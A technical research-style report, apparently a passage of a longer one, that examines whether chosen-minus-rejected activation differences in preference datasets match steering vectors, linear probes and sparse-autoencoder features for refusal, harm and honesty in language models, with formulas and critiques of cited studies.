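# Do chosen-minus-rejected activation differences recover the same concepts that steering vectors find?

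## What are chosen-minus-rejected differences, steering vectors, probes and sparse features?

In preference training, developers show a language model pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better, and adjust the model's weights to make it more likely to write responses like the better ones. This stage usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. These two stages shape much of what people notice about a chat assistant, such as when it refuses and how long its answers are.

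As a language model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher can record the activations on the better response in a pair, subtract the activations on the worse one, and average the differences over many pairs to get the chosen-minus-rejected vector. Researchers who study the insides of language models use almost the same subtraction to build steering vectors, which they add to a model's activations to make a behaviour, such as refusal or honesty, more or less likely. If the chosen-minus-rejected vector pointed to the same concepts as steering vectors, a developer could inspect a preference dataset and see what a model would learn from it before training. Whether it does is an open question. The literature uses several of these terms loosely, so they need defining first.

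### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair is one prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Suppose a user writes that their landlord is keeping the deposit, and asks how to get into his locked office and take the paperwork. The chosen response declines to help with a break-in and explains how to file a small-claims case, while the rejected response explains how to force the lock. The label holds only one bit of information, so it records which response the annotator preferred but not whether they cared about the refusal, the avoided crime, the useful legal tip or the tone.

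Some pairs come from people, as in the PRISM dataset, which has feedback from 1,500 participants in 75 countries on value-laden prompts. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) analyse PRISM together with Community Alignment, a five-country study of 15,000 participants, in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. In a few datasets, responses are judged on more than one criterion. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate annotations for helpfulness and harmlessness, so one response can rank higher for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) use it for training in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*.

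Most of the popular datasets are now synthetic, according to *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on training from human feedback. For UltraFeedback and Tülu 3, a strong model rated responses from a pool of other models. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used a simpler method, in which a large model (Qwen 3 32B) wrote the chosen responses and a small one (Qwen 3 0.6B) wrote the rejected ones. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares training on response pairs from two fixed models, as in this simpler method, with training on pairs from a pool and a judge, holding the prompts and the underlying quality difference fixed. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model in training favours the chosen response, differed by about 27% between the two set-ups. The figures should have been close if the model had learned only from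 quality, so it probably also learned from some trace of which model wrote each response.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a widely used way to train on such pairs. It minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

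Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the chosen response, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The term $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, typically the SFT model (*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right*, 2026). The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the new model can move from the reference.

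At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. Lambert points out that in practice the probabilities of both responses often fall, with the rejected one falling further.

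The DPO loss has no terms for honesty, harm or activations. Researchers measure the chosen-minus-rejected vector separately, and DPO never computes it.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token it keeps one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, writes the update in two steps, leaving out a normalisation:

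$$\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \text{attn}^{(\ell)}, \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} + \text{mlp}^{(\ell)}$$

The vector $h_i^{(\ell)}$ belongs to token $i$ at layer $\ell$. The attention part of the layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP part processes the information now at token $i$. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 entries.

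Each layer only adds to the sum, so anything a researcher inserts at one layer carries forward to later layers. Steering relies on this when it replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ reduces the behaviour.

### Four ways to get a direction

**Difference of means.** Collect pairs of texts in which one text shows a behaviour and the other does not, record an activation on each, and average the differences. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, give a formula that, written out for one layer, is

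$$v = \frac{(a_1^+ - a_1^-) + (a_2^+ - a_2^-) + \dots + (a_N^+ - a_N^-)}{N}$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the activation on prompt $i$ followed by the response that shows the behaviour, and $a_i^{-}$ the activation on the same prompt followed by the response that does not. With $N = 1$ this is activation addition. With hundreds of pairs it is contrastive activation addition (CAA). The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so shuffling which positive text goes with which negative text leaves $v$ unchanged. Matching the prompts still helps, since whatever the two piles of text have in common cancels out.

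The researcher also has to choose which tokens to read activations from. In a multiple-choice test, this is the answer letter. For free text, Hundia and colleagues compare the average over all response tokens, the last response token, and the last token before the response.

**First principal component.** Representation engineering, another family of methods, starts from the same paired differences $d_i = a_i^+ - a_i^-$ but looks for the line along which they vary most:

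$$w = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \sum_i \left(w \cdot (d_i - \bar{d})\right)^2$$

The bar marks the average. Principal component analysis normally subtracts it, which here removes the quantity that CAA keeps, so the two methods can give different results on the same data. Flipping the order of subtraction in half of the pairs avoids this by bringing the average close to zero. The component's sign is also arbitrary, so someone has to decide which direction means "more honest".

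**Linear probe.** A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. Logistic regression fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$P(\text{property present} \mid a) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

comes out high on texts with the property and low on texts without it. The direction is $w$. A good probe shows that the information is present in the activations, which is weaker than showing that the model acts on it. Inference-time intervention, a method for making models more truthful, uses both kinds of direction. As Akar describes it, the method trains a probe on each attention head to find the heads that best separate true from false answers, then steers those heads along the difference of means.

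Probes and differences of means often have similar directions when they are computed from the same data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and -1 for opposite ones. Averaged over layers, the similarity was between 0.94 and 0.99 for compassion in two models and for honesty in a Llama model, and 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model.

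**Sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature.** The other three recipes need someone to name the concept and collect examples of it. An SAE needs neither. It is a network that learns to rewrite any activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary:

$$z_j = \text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j - \theta_j), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j f_j$$

Each $f_j$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $z_j$ is how strongly it is active. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $\theta_j$ is a learned threshold that keeps the feature inactive when the match is weak. Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_0$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty for each active feature. The version in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) has 16,384 features for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. People or other models then read the texts on which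 a feature is active and give it a label such as "refusal". Applied to preference pairs, an SAE gives a list of features that are more active on one response than on the other, whereas a difference of means gives a single direction.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat most of these tools as interchangeable. In their framework the activation of an SAE feature, the projection onto a steering vector and the logit of a probe (the value $w \cdot a + b$) are all estimates of one quantity, the log-odds that a response expresses a concept. They then write the ideal outcome of preference training as

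$$\log \pi^*(y\mid x) = \log \pi_0(y\mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\pi^*$ the model after it, $c_i$ the score for concept $i$, and $K(x)$ a constant that depends only on the prompt. If this holds, a preference label is a bundle of concept scores, and a researcher should be able to take the bundle apart. The derivation assumes that the rewarded behaviours are statistically independent. In the landlord example they plainly aren't: on a dangerous prompt the harmless response is usually also the refusing one.

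### One formula, two kinds of pairs

La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, compute the chosen-minus-rejected vector from 100 preference pairs in mathematics or coding by subtracting the average activations on the rejected responses from the average on the chosen ones. Their method is the same as CAA except for details such as leaving out the question and reading only certain template tokens. *FineSteer* (2026) also subtracts the average for undesired responses from the average for preferred ones, and calls the result a "global steering vector". The terminology also overlaps in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), which calls the pairs that CAA uses "preference data pairs", though nobody had expressed an overall preference between the two responses in each pair.

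The two vectors differ in how people made the pairs. A concept vector is a steering vector computed from pairs of texts that someone built to differ in one named concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives a typical example for short-sightedness. The prompt offers a choice between 100 dollars after a week (option A) and 10 dollars now (option B). The positive text ends with the letter B and the negative text ends with the letter A, but the texts are otherwise identical.

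For refusal, *C-ΔΘ* (2026) combines each of 100 harmless instructions with each of 100 refusing templates and each of 100 complying templates. This gives 10,000 texts per side, with the same mix of topics on both. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) uses no preference labels and makes its 800 pairs only by inserting two opposed words into template sentences.

Preference pairs are not balanced like this. In the landlord example, the two responses differ in refusal, harm, legal content and probably length, and the average keeps whatever differs consistently across the dataset. So the formula guarantees very little about whether the two vectors agree. Even two careful attempts to capture one concept can produce different vectors. Eldagla and colleagues had two different models write contrasting texts for six concepts from identical prompts, and compared the resulting vectors. The average cosine similarity was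 0.67. For one concept, repetition, it was -0.25, meaning the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, although both sets of texts looked correct on inspection.

### Three objects called a "preference vector"

The chosen-minus-rejected vector compares two texts inside one model. Writing $h_M(x,y)$ for the activation of model $M$ on prompt $x$ followed by response $y$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[h_M(x,y^+) - h_M(x,y^-)\right]$$

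The training shift compares two models on one text $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[h_{\text{after}}(t) - h_{\text{before}}(t)\right]$$

Other kinds of training besides preference training also shift a model's activations. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) averages the difference in activations between a base model and a narrowly fine-tuned one on identical prompts, and uses the result as a steering vector. The chosen-minus-rejected vector exists before any preference training and depends on the data and the starting model, while the training shift depends on what the optimiser then did with the data. Experiments are needed to tell whether one predicts the other.

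The remaining object involves no averaging over texts. A model's output layer holds one vector $e_y$, an output embedding, for each token $y$ in its vocabulary. The log-probability of a token is $\langle h(x), e_y\rangle$ minus a normalising term that is the same for every token, so when one compares two candidate next tokens the normalising term cancels:

$$\log \pi(y^+\mid x) - \log \pi(y^-\mid x) = \langle h(x),\, e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}\rangle$$

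Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, call $e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$ the preference vector and argue from it that DPO works by pushing activations in one fixed direction. The identity is correct for single tokens, but Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, point out that for whole responses it holds exactly only at the position where the two first differ. The identity also gives no common direction across examples, because the tokens at that position change from pair to pair. The landlord responses might first differ at "No" and "Sure", and two answers about a recipe at a different pair of words.

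Raina and colleagues also conflate two of the objects. They call a vector $v^\star$ the "dataset-averaged preference vector", but their formula for it is the average activation after DPO minus the average before, which is the training shift. Their steering experiments with $v^\star$ are therefore evidence about the training shift.

Liang and colleagues instead use the name for the difference in weights between a model trained on a set of preference pairs and one trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped. This difference has as many entries as the model has parameters, so we can't measure the angle between it and an activation vector.

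### Refusal, harm and honesty

Refusal is a behaviour in which the model declines to do what the user asked. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and finds that these directions differ. The directions for refusals based on safety or content policy are closer to each other than to those for refusals made because the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague.

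Harm is a property of content, either of what the user asks for or of what the model writes. It often occurs with refusal in the data, but a model can treat the two separately, and *Genesis Steering* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues for this. Akar's "refusal" vector is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, with no response attached. Given that contrast, it could equally be called a harmfulness vector.

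A model is honest when what it writes matches what it internally represents as true, and truthful when what it writes matches the world. A model that repeats a mistake it has absorbed is therefore honest but untruthful. Datasets of true and false answers test truthfulness directly, but they test honesty only if we assume the model knows the answers. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) warns more generally against tying a high-level behaviour to a single direction, and all three targets give some reason to take this warning seriously.

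### The closest direct comparison

No published study appears to have compared a plain chosen-minus-rejected vector with concept vectors for refusal, harm and honesty. Eldagla and colleagues come closest, using a reward model (a model that scores responses) built on Llama 3.1 8B. For each pair, they took the difference between the activations on the preferred and rejected responses, then fitted one direction, shared by all annotators, that best predicted the preferences. They measured its cosine similarity to eleven concept vectors, built from contrasting texts written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared the results with those for 10,000 random directions.

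Seven concepts had similarities above chance, but the similarities were tiny. The highest were 0.077 for confidence and 0.065 for helpfulness. Factuality, the listed concept closest to truthfulness, scored 0.035, just above the threshold for beating chance, while safety fell below it at 0.030. The list did not include refusal.

Preference data may still be related to safety despite this result. The safety vector had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the "values" vector, so it was not a clean measure of harm. The direction they tested was also fitted. They did compute the plain average of preferred minus other responses, but compared it only with the reward head, the direction the reward model uses to produce its score. The similarity was 0.43 on PRISM and 0.45 on Community Alignment.

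The reward head had a similarity of 0.42 to the safety vector. Geometrically, these figures allow the similarity between the plain average and the safety vector to be anywhere from about -0.6 to almost 1. Answering this report's question therefore requires combining studies that each compare some of the methods on some of the concepts.

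## When do two methods count as having found the same concept?

Researchers compare concept directions in several ways. Some measure the angle between two vectors, while others compare whole groups of directions. Some test whether a direction found on one dataset can classify examples from another, or steer a model with each vector separately and compare the text it writes. Two vectors can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim that two methods "found the same concept" means little unless we know which test was used.

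### Cosine similarity and its chance level

The cosine similarity of $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. We can rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first axis, which makes the cosine the first entry of a random unit vector. The squares of the $d$ entries add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$. Llama 3.1 8B has $d = 4096$, which gives a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. About 95% of random pairs fall between -0.03 and 0.03.

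By this standard, the cosine similarity of 0.077 that Eldagla and colleagues found between their preference direction and the confidence vector is almost five standard deviations above chance. But only 0.077², or about 0.6%, of either vector's squared length lies along the other.

Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, too. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, and vectors computed by averaging activations tend to align with the high-variance ones. If most of the variation lay in 100 dimensions, the cosine similarity between unrelated vectors would have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a similarity of 0.15 would be unremarkable. A stricter baseline would repeatedly shuffle the labels in one dataset, recompute the vector, and measure its similarity to the vector from the other method.

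It also helps to know how consistent a method's vectors are across samples. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) recomputed steering vectors from different random samples of the same data. With 5 to 30 examples the vectors varied widely, but with 200 to 500 their cosine similarity was above 0.99. With samples that large, a similarity of 0.6 between two methods' vectors reflects a real difference rather than sampling noise.

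### Overlap between groups of directions

A concept may need more than one direction. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, take the 20 leading directions for each concept and define

$$\text{Overlap}(A,B) = \frac{1}{k}\,\|U_A^\top U_B\|_F^2$$

The columns of $U_A$ and $U_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $k$ for each concept. The formula sums the squared cosines between every column of $U_A$ and every column of $U_B$, then divides by $k$. It gives 0 for perpendicular subspaces, 1 for identical ones, and the squared cosine when $k = 1$. The chance level is $k/d$, or about 0.005 for 20 directions in 4,096 dimensions.

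In Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap was 0.32 between sentiment and depression, and about 0.10 between each of these and political leaning. Although sentiment and depression are different concepts, their overlap is more than sixty times the chance level. An overlap above chance is therefore weak evidence that two methods found the same concept. The shared directions may reflect topic or wording.

A related measure, coverage, is the fraction of a single vector's squared length that lies inside a subspace. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fitted 20 directions on some groups of texts and tested them on a held-out group. In Llama, the directions covered 85% of the mean difference for sentiment in a new review domain, but only 58% of the mean difference for political stance on a new topic. Even one method applied to one concept can therefore give results that only partly agree when the subject matter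 changes.

### Classifying each other's data

A third test is to project the activations from one dataset onto a direction computed on another, and check whether the scores separate the first dataset's two classes. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. This test is easier to pass than a cosine comparison, because parts of the vector that don't affect the ranking don't lower the AUROC.

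A direction can classify examples in two datasets without representing the intended concept, if the datasets have something else in common. For example, if refusals are shorter than compliant answers in both, a direction for length will separate refusals from compliant answers, and a researcher could mistake it for a refusal direction.

Even a clean result shows only that a direction can be used to detect the concept. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), logistic probes trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, were more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. The logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from an earlier layer, predicted the effect of steering better. Across 24 two-way concepts, its accuracy at its best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the steering effect, depending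 on the model. These concepts all have one-token answers, which makes them simpler than refusal or honesty.

Conversely, a vector can steer a model even when a reading test fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a model carry out a task, and finds cases where they steer the model although the logit lens fails to recover the answer.

### Why a probe and a difference of means can differ on identical data

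Suppose the activations in two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the same within-class covariance $S$, and let $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. The best classifier compares how likely an activation $a$ is under each class:

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid 1)}{p(a\mid 0)} = -\tfrac12(a-\mu_1)^\top S^{-1}(a-\mu_1) + \tfrac12(a-\mu_0)^\top S^{-1}(a-\mu_0) = (S^{-1}\delta)\cdot a + \text{constant}$$

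The terms quadratic in $a$ cancel because both classes have the same $S$. This leaves a linear probe that points along $S^{-1}\delta$, whereas the difference of means points along $\delta$.

Take $\delta = (1,1)$ and $S = \text{diag}(1,9)$. The class means are equally far apart in both dimensions, but the second dimension is noisier, with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. The probe direction is $S^{-1}\delta = (1, 1/9)$, and

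$$\cos(\delta, S^{-1}\delta) = \frac{1 + 1/9}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1 + 1/81}} \approx 0.78$$

The probe gives almost no weight to the noisy dimension, which makes it a better classifier. With equal class sizes, it gets 70% of examples right, compared with 62% for the difference of means, $\delta$. But when the concept changes, the average activation moves equally in both dimensions, and only $\delta$ points in that direction.

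*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses older terms from the statistician Stefan Haufe and colleagues. It calls a probe a "filter", the direction from which the concept is easiest to read, and a difference of means a "pattern", the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. According to a lemma in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the two coincide only if $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $S$, meaning that multiplying by $S$ stretches $\delta$ without turning it. Otherwise the cosine between them is guaranteed only to be at least the ratio of the smallest variance to the largest, which is 1/9 in the example. Real activations have far more unequal variances, so the guaranteed minimum is close to zero.

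Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the gap in three mid-sized models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They had fewer examples than dimensions, so $S$ had no inverse, and they used

$$w_\lambda \propto (S + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

A small $\lambda$ gives a direction close to the ideal probe, and a very large one gives the difference of means. They tested 13 values of $\lambda$, along with $\delta$, on true and false answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark and on positive and negative Yelp reviews. To make the steering comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

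The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The directions that steered best were much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction near the best probe changed the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. The cosine between the two directions was 0.25 to 0.46. In Llama, even a cosine of 0.25 is about sixteen standard deviations above chance, but one might have expected a value near 1 because both vectors came from the same labels and activations.

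A low cosine between a probe and a difference vector therefore does not prove that they found different concepts. Multiplying the ideal probe by the covariance turns it back into the difference of means, as in the example, where $S\,(1, 1/9) = (1,1)$. A researcher could convert a probe this way before measuring its angle to a chosen-minus-rejected vector, although errors in the estimated covariance would carry over.

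These cosines are much lower than the 0.80 to 0.99 in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, which also compared probes with differences of means. Regularisation may explain part of the gap. A logistic probe's direction is nearly the difference of means when the classes are balanced and a penalty keeps the probe's weights close to zero. The direction therefore depends on the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with the concept.

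### Changing behaviour in the same way

For anyone who wants to control a model, the natural test is whether two vectors have the same effect on what it writes. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this test can never single out one direction. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately linear:

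$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

The matrix $J$ gives how much each output score responds to each entry of the activation. If a nonzero vector $v_0$ has no effect on the output, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then $J(v + cv_0) = Jv$ for any steering vector $v$ and any number $c$. Infinitely many steering vectors therefore have the same effect on the output.

The algebra is correct, but it needs such a $v_0$ to exist. A model has many more output scores than activation dimensions, so $J$ need not map any direction to zero. $J$ also differs from prompt to prompt, and it would have to map $v_0$ to zero on all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the space of such directions from how activations vary over 200 prompts, but they acknowledge that they did not check whether this estimate matches the directions that $J$ maps to zero. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can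 span at most 200 dimensions, so this method would have classed at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions as inert regardless of their effect on the output.

Their experiments use Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts, steered at the middle layer, and scored the output with text classifiers. They then added a random perpendicular vector and steered again. They compared the scores using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. The average $d$ was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

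They also compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two ranged from -0.54 to +0.32, while Cohen's $d$ stayed below 0.27, and below 0.2 in eight of the ten cases. They conclude that the vectors point in different directions but are behaviourally equivalent.

This conclusion holds only if steering had a noticeable effect to begin with. Two vectors that both do nothing will also get the same scores. The paper has no table of scores for the unsteered model. It does include a sweep of steering strengths that starts at zero, but the result it draws from the sweep is that the two curves stay close together, as two flat curves would. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that steering reliably shifted behaviour in the intended direction. Their measurements of next-token scores do confirm that steering changed the model's output, though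 not that it changed the trait. The case with a cosine of -0.54, for sentiment in Llama, is a reason for doubt. If one vector made the text more positive, a vector pointing partly the opposite way should not have matched it. (With the principal component's arbitrary sign flipped, the figure would be +0.54.)

The size of the added vector is a further problem. The perpendicular vector had length 1, whereas the steering vector was a raw difference of means whose length the paper does not give. If that length was 10, adding the perpendicular vector turned the steering vector by less than 6 degrees. Sadeghi and Becker reported that, in the same Llama model at a nearby layer, whole activations had a length of about 10, and a push of about 1 along the truthfulness direction changed predictions on unrelated text by only 0.0013 nats. A random vector of length 1 would therefore probably have made little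 difference, whether or not it lay in an invisible space.

Venkatesh and Kurapath did match the vectors' lengths in one test, and the equivalence mostly disappeared. They measured how far steering moved the next-token scores, and how much further the scores moved when they added a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector. If perpendicular directions didn't affect the output, the addition would have moved the scores by roughly zero. It moved them 85% to 105% as far as steering had in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama.

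The paper emphasises a different comparison, in which adding the perpendicular vector moved the scores 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. But a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, so the replacement is a change of about $\sqrt{2}$ times that length, and geometry alone predicts a ratio near $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. The Qwen ratios of 0.67 to 0.73 are close to this, so only the lower Llama ratios need another explanation.

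In another test, on prompts like those used to compute the vector, Cohen's $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise should lower $d$, because it increases the standard deviation by which the mean difference is divided.

The experiments therefore show little more than that small changes to a vector have small effects. A convincing test would report scores for the unsteered model and for the model steered with each vector and with a random vector of matched strength. Sadeghi and Becker came close when they steered models toward answering "I don't know" to trivia questions. For wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, steering raised the abstention rate by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. A random direction with the same side effects raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

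### How reliably steering vectors work

Braun and colleagues provide better evidence that different vectors can have similar effects. They computed steering vectors for 36 multiple-choice datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat, using seven prompt formats that varied in whether they included the answer, an instruction or worked examples. On average, vectors from all seven formats shifted the model toward the target answers, and no format was clearly best. Yet vectors computed from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. So it seems possible for two nearly perpendicular vectors to steer about equally well.

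The averages hide a lot of variation, however. Steering made the target answer less likely on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Two vectors could have the same average effect while helping on different questions, so a behavioural comparison should match results question by question.

Steering strength also affects the comparison. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours and found that as they increased the strength, the target trait strengthened and then weakened, while coherence fell throughout. Two vectors could therefore get equal scores at a single strength even if one is still below its peak and the other is past it.

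Several researchers have looked for a property of the activations that predicts whether steering will work. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared distance between the class means by the total variance within the classes:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\text{Tr}(S^+) + \text{Tr}(S^-)}$$

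In the two-dimensional example above, this ratio would be $2/(10+10) = 0.1$. Across six models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the model responded to steering. Braun and colleagues likewise found that steering worked better when the two classes overlapped less along the steering direction and when the individual activation differences pointed the same way.

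Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations in which they knew the true concept direction. In these, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched that direction. If this result carries over to real models, the ratio would be a useful check on any difference vector, including one from preference pairs, because it requires no steering. But the evidence from real models is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions.

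Bas and Novak found no such relationship. Their measure of separation correlated at -0.045 with steering success. They describe the measure in one place as a difference between average activations and in another as a difference between trait scores, and neither version accounts for the spread within each class. They also had a model grade free text, while the other two studies compared the scores of answer options. So the results don't directly conflict. Billa's early layers are a clearer counterexample, since the classes there were easy to separate but steering did nothing. Good separation seems to make success more likely without guaranteeing it.

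### Source text and token position

Two vectors can also differ because researchers chose different texts to compare. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues give the example of contrasting "This film is wonderful" with either "This film is awful" or "This film lasts two hours". Both contrasts yield a vector for positive sentiment. In tests on sentiment, depression and political stance, they moved activations the same distance along each kind of vector and scored the results with the same classifier, which distinguishes the two opposite poles. The vectors from opposites changed the classifier's score by 0.29 on average, and the vectors from neutral texts changed it by 0.06. In preference data, the rejected response is the comparison text, and it may be the opposite of the chosen response, a neutral alternative or a slightly worse answer.

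Token position also has a large effect. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering procedure fixed and varied only where they read the activations. They tested three models on targets such as mentioning an object, adopting a style, refusing, and writing nonsense, and took the best result over a range of layers and strengths. The table gives the average success rates.

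| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The prompt-only texts contained an instruction, such as to use many emojis, but no answer. They worked best when Ye and colleagues read the activations at the last token, just before the model would have started to reply. Texts containing only an emoji-filled answer worked poorly, even though they fully displayed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering depends more on what the model is about to do than on what the text already contains.

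They then tested whether the same signal explains why some answers do yield good vectors. They took the vectors averaged over prompt and answer and removed the component along a direction computed just before the behaviour begins. Success fell from 0.52 to 0.31 in Gemma, from 0.53 to 0.33 in Qwen and from 0.23 to 0.15 in Llama.

The chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair follow the same prompt. A language model's activation at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the two activations are identical at the last prompt token and their difference is zero. A chosen-minus-rejected vector has to come from response tokens, whereas researchers often compute refusal vectors at the end of the prompt, by contrasting harmful with harmless requests. A low cosine similarity between the two vectors could therefore reflect the difference in token position, even if the preference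 data contain many refusals. To rule this out, a comparison would need to compute the refusal vector from response tokens as well.

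## What does the average chosen-minus-rejected difference contain?

The average has a component for every attribute that is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. The component is larger when the attribute differs more between the two sets of responses and when the model represents it more strongly. Refusal can be present in the vector but account for little of its direction, because formatting, length and many other attributes also add components.

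### A weighted sum of attributes

Suppose that the activation on a response is a sum of separate contributions:

$$h(x,y) = c(x) + \sum_k a_k(x,y)\, s_k u_k + \varepsilon(x,y)$$

Here $c(x)$ is the part of the activation that depends only on the prompt. Each $k$ is an attribute such as refusing or using bullet points, and $a_k(x,y)$ is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The unit vector $u_k$ is the attribute's direction in the model, $s_k$ is how far the attribute moves the activation, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever else varies from response to response.

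Subtracting the rejected response from the chosen one cancels $c(x)$ and leaves

$$\sum_k \left[a_k(x,y^+) - a_k(x,y^-)\right] s_k u_k + \text{noise}$$

For the landlord pair, the bracket is +1 for refusing and for legal information, -1 for break-in instructions, and 0 for anything the two responses share. Averaged over many pairs, the bracket becomes $D_k$, the share of chosen responses with attribute $k$ minus the share of rejected responses with it. If the noise averages out, the chosen-minus-rejected vector is

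$$\bar d \approx \sum_k D_k\, s_k u_k$$

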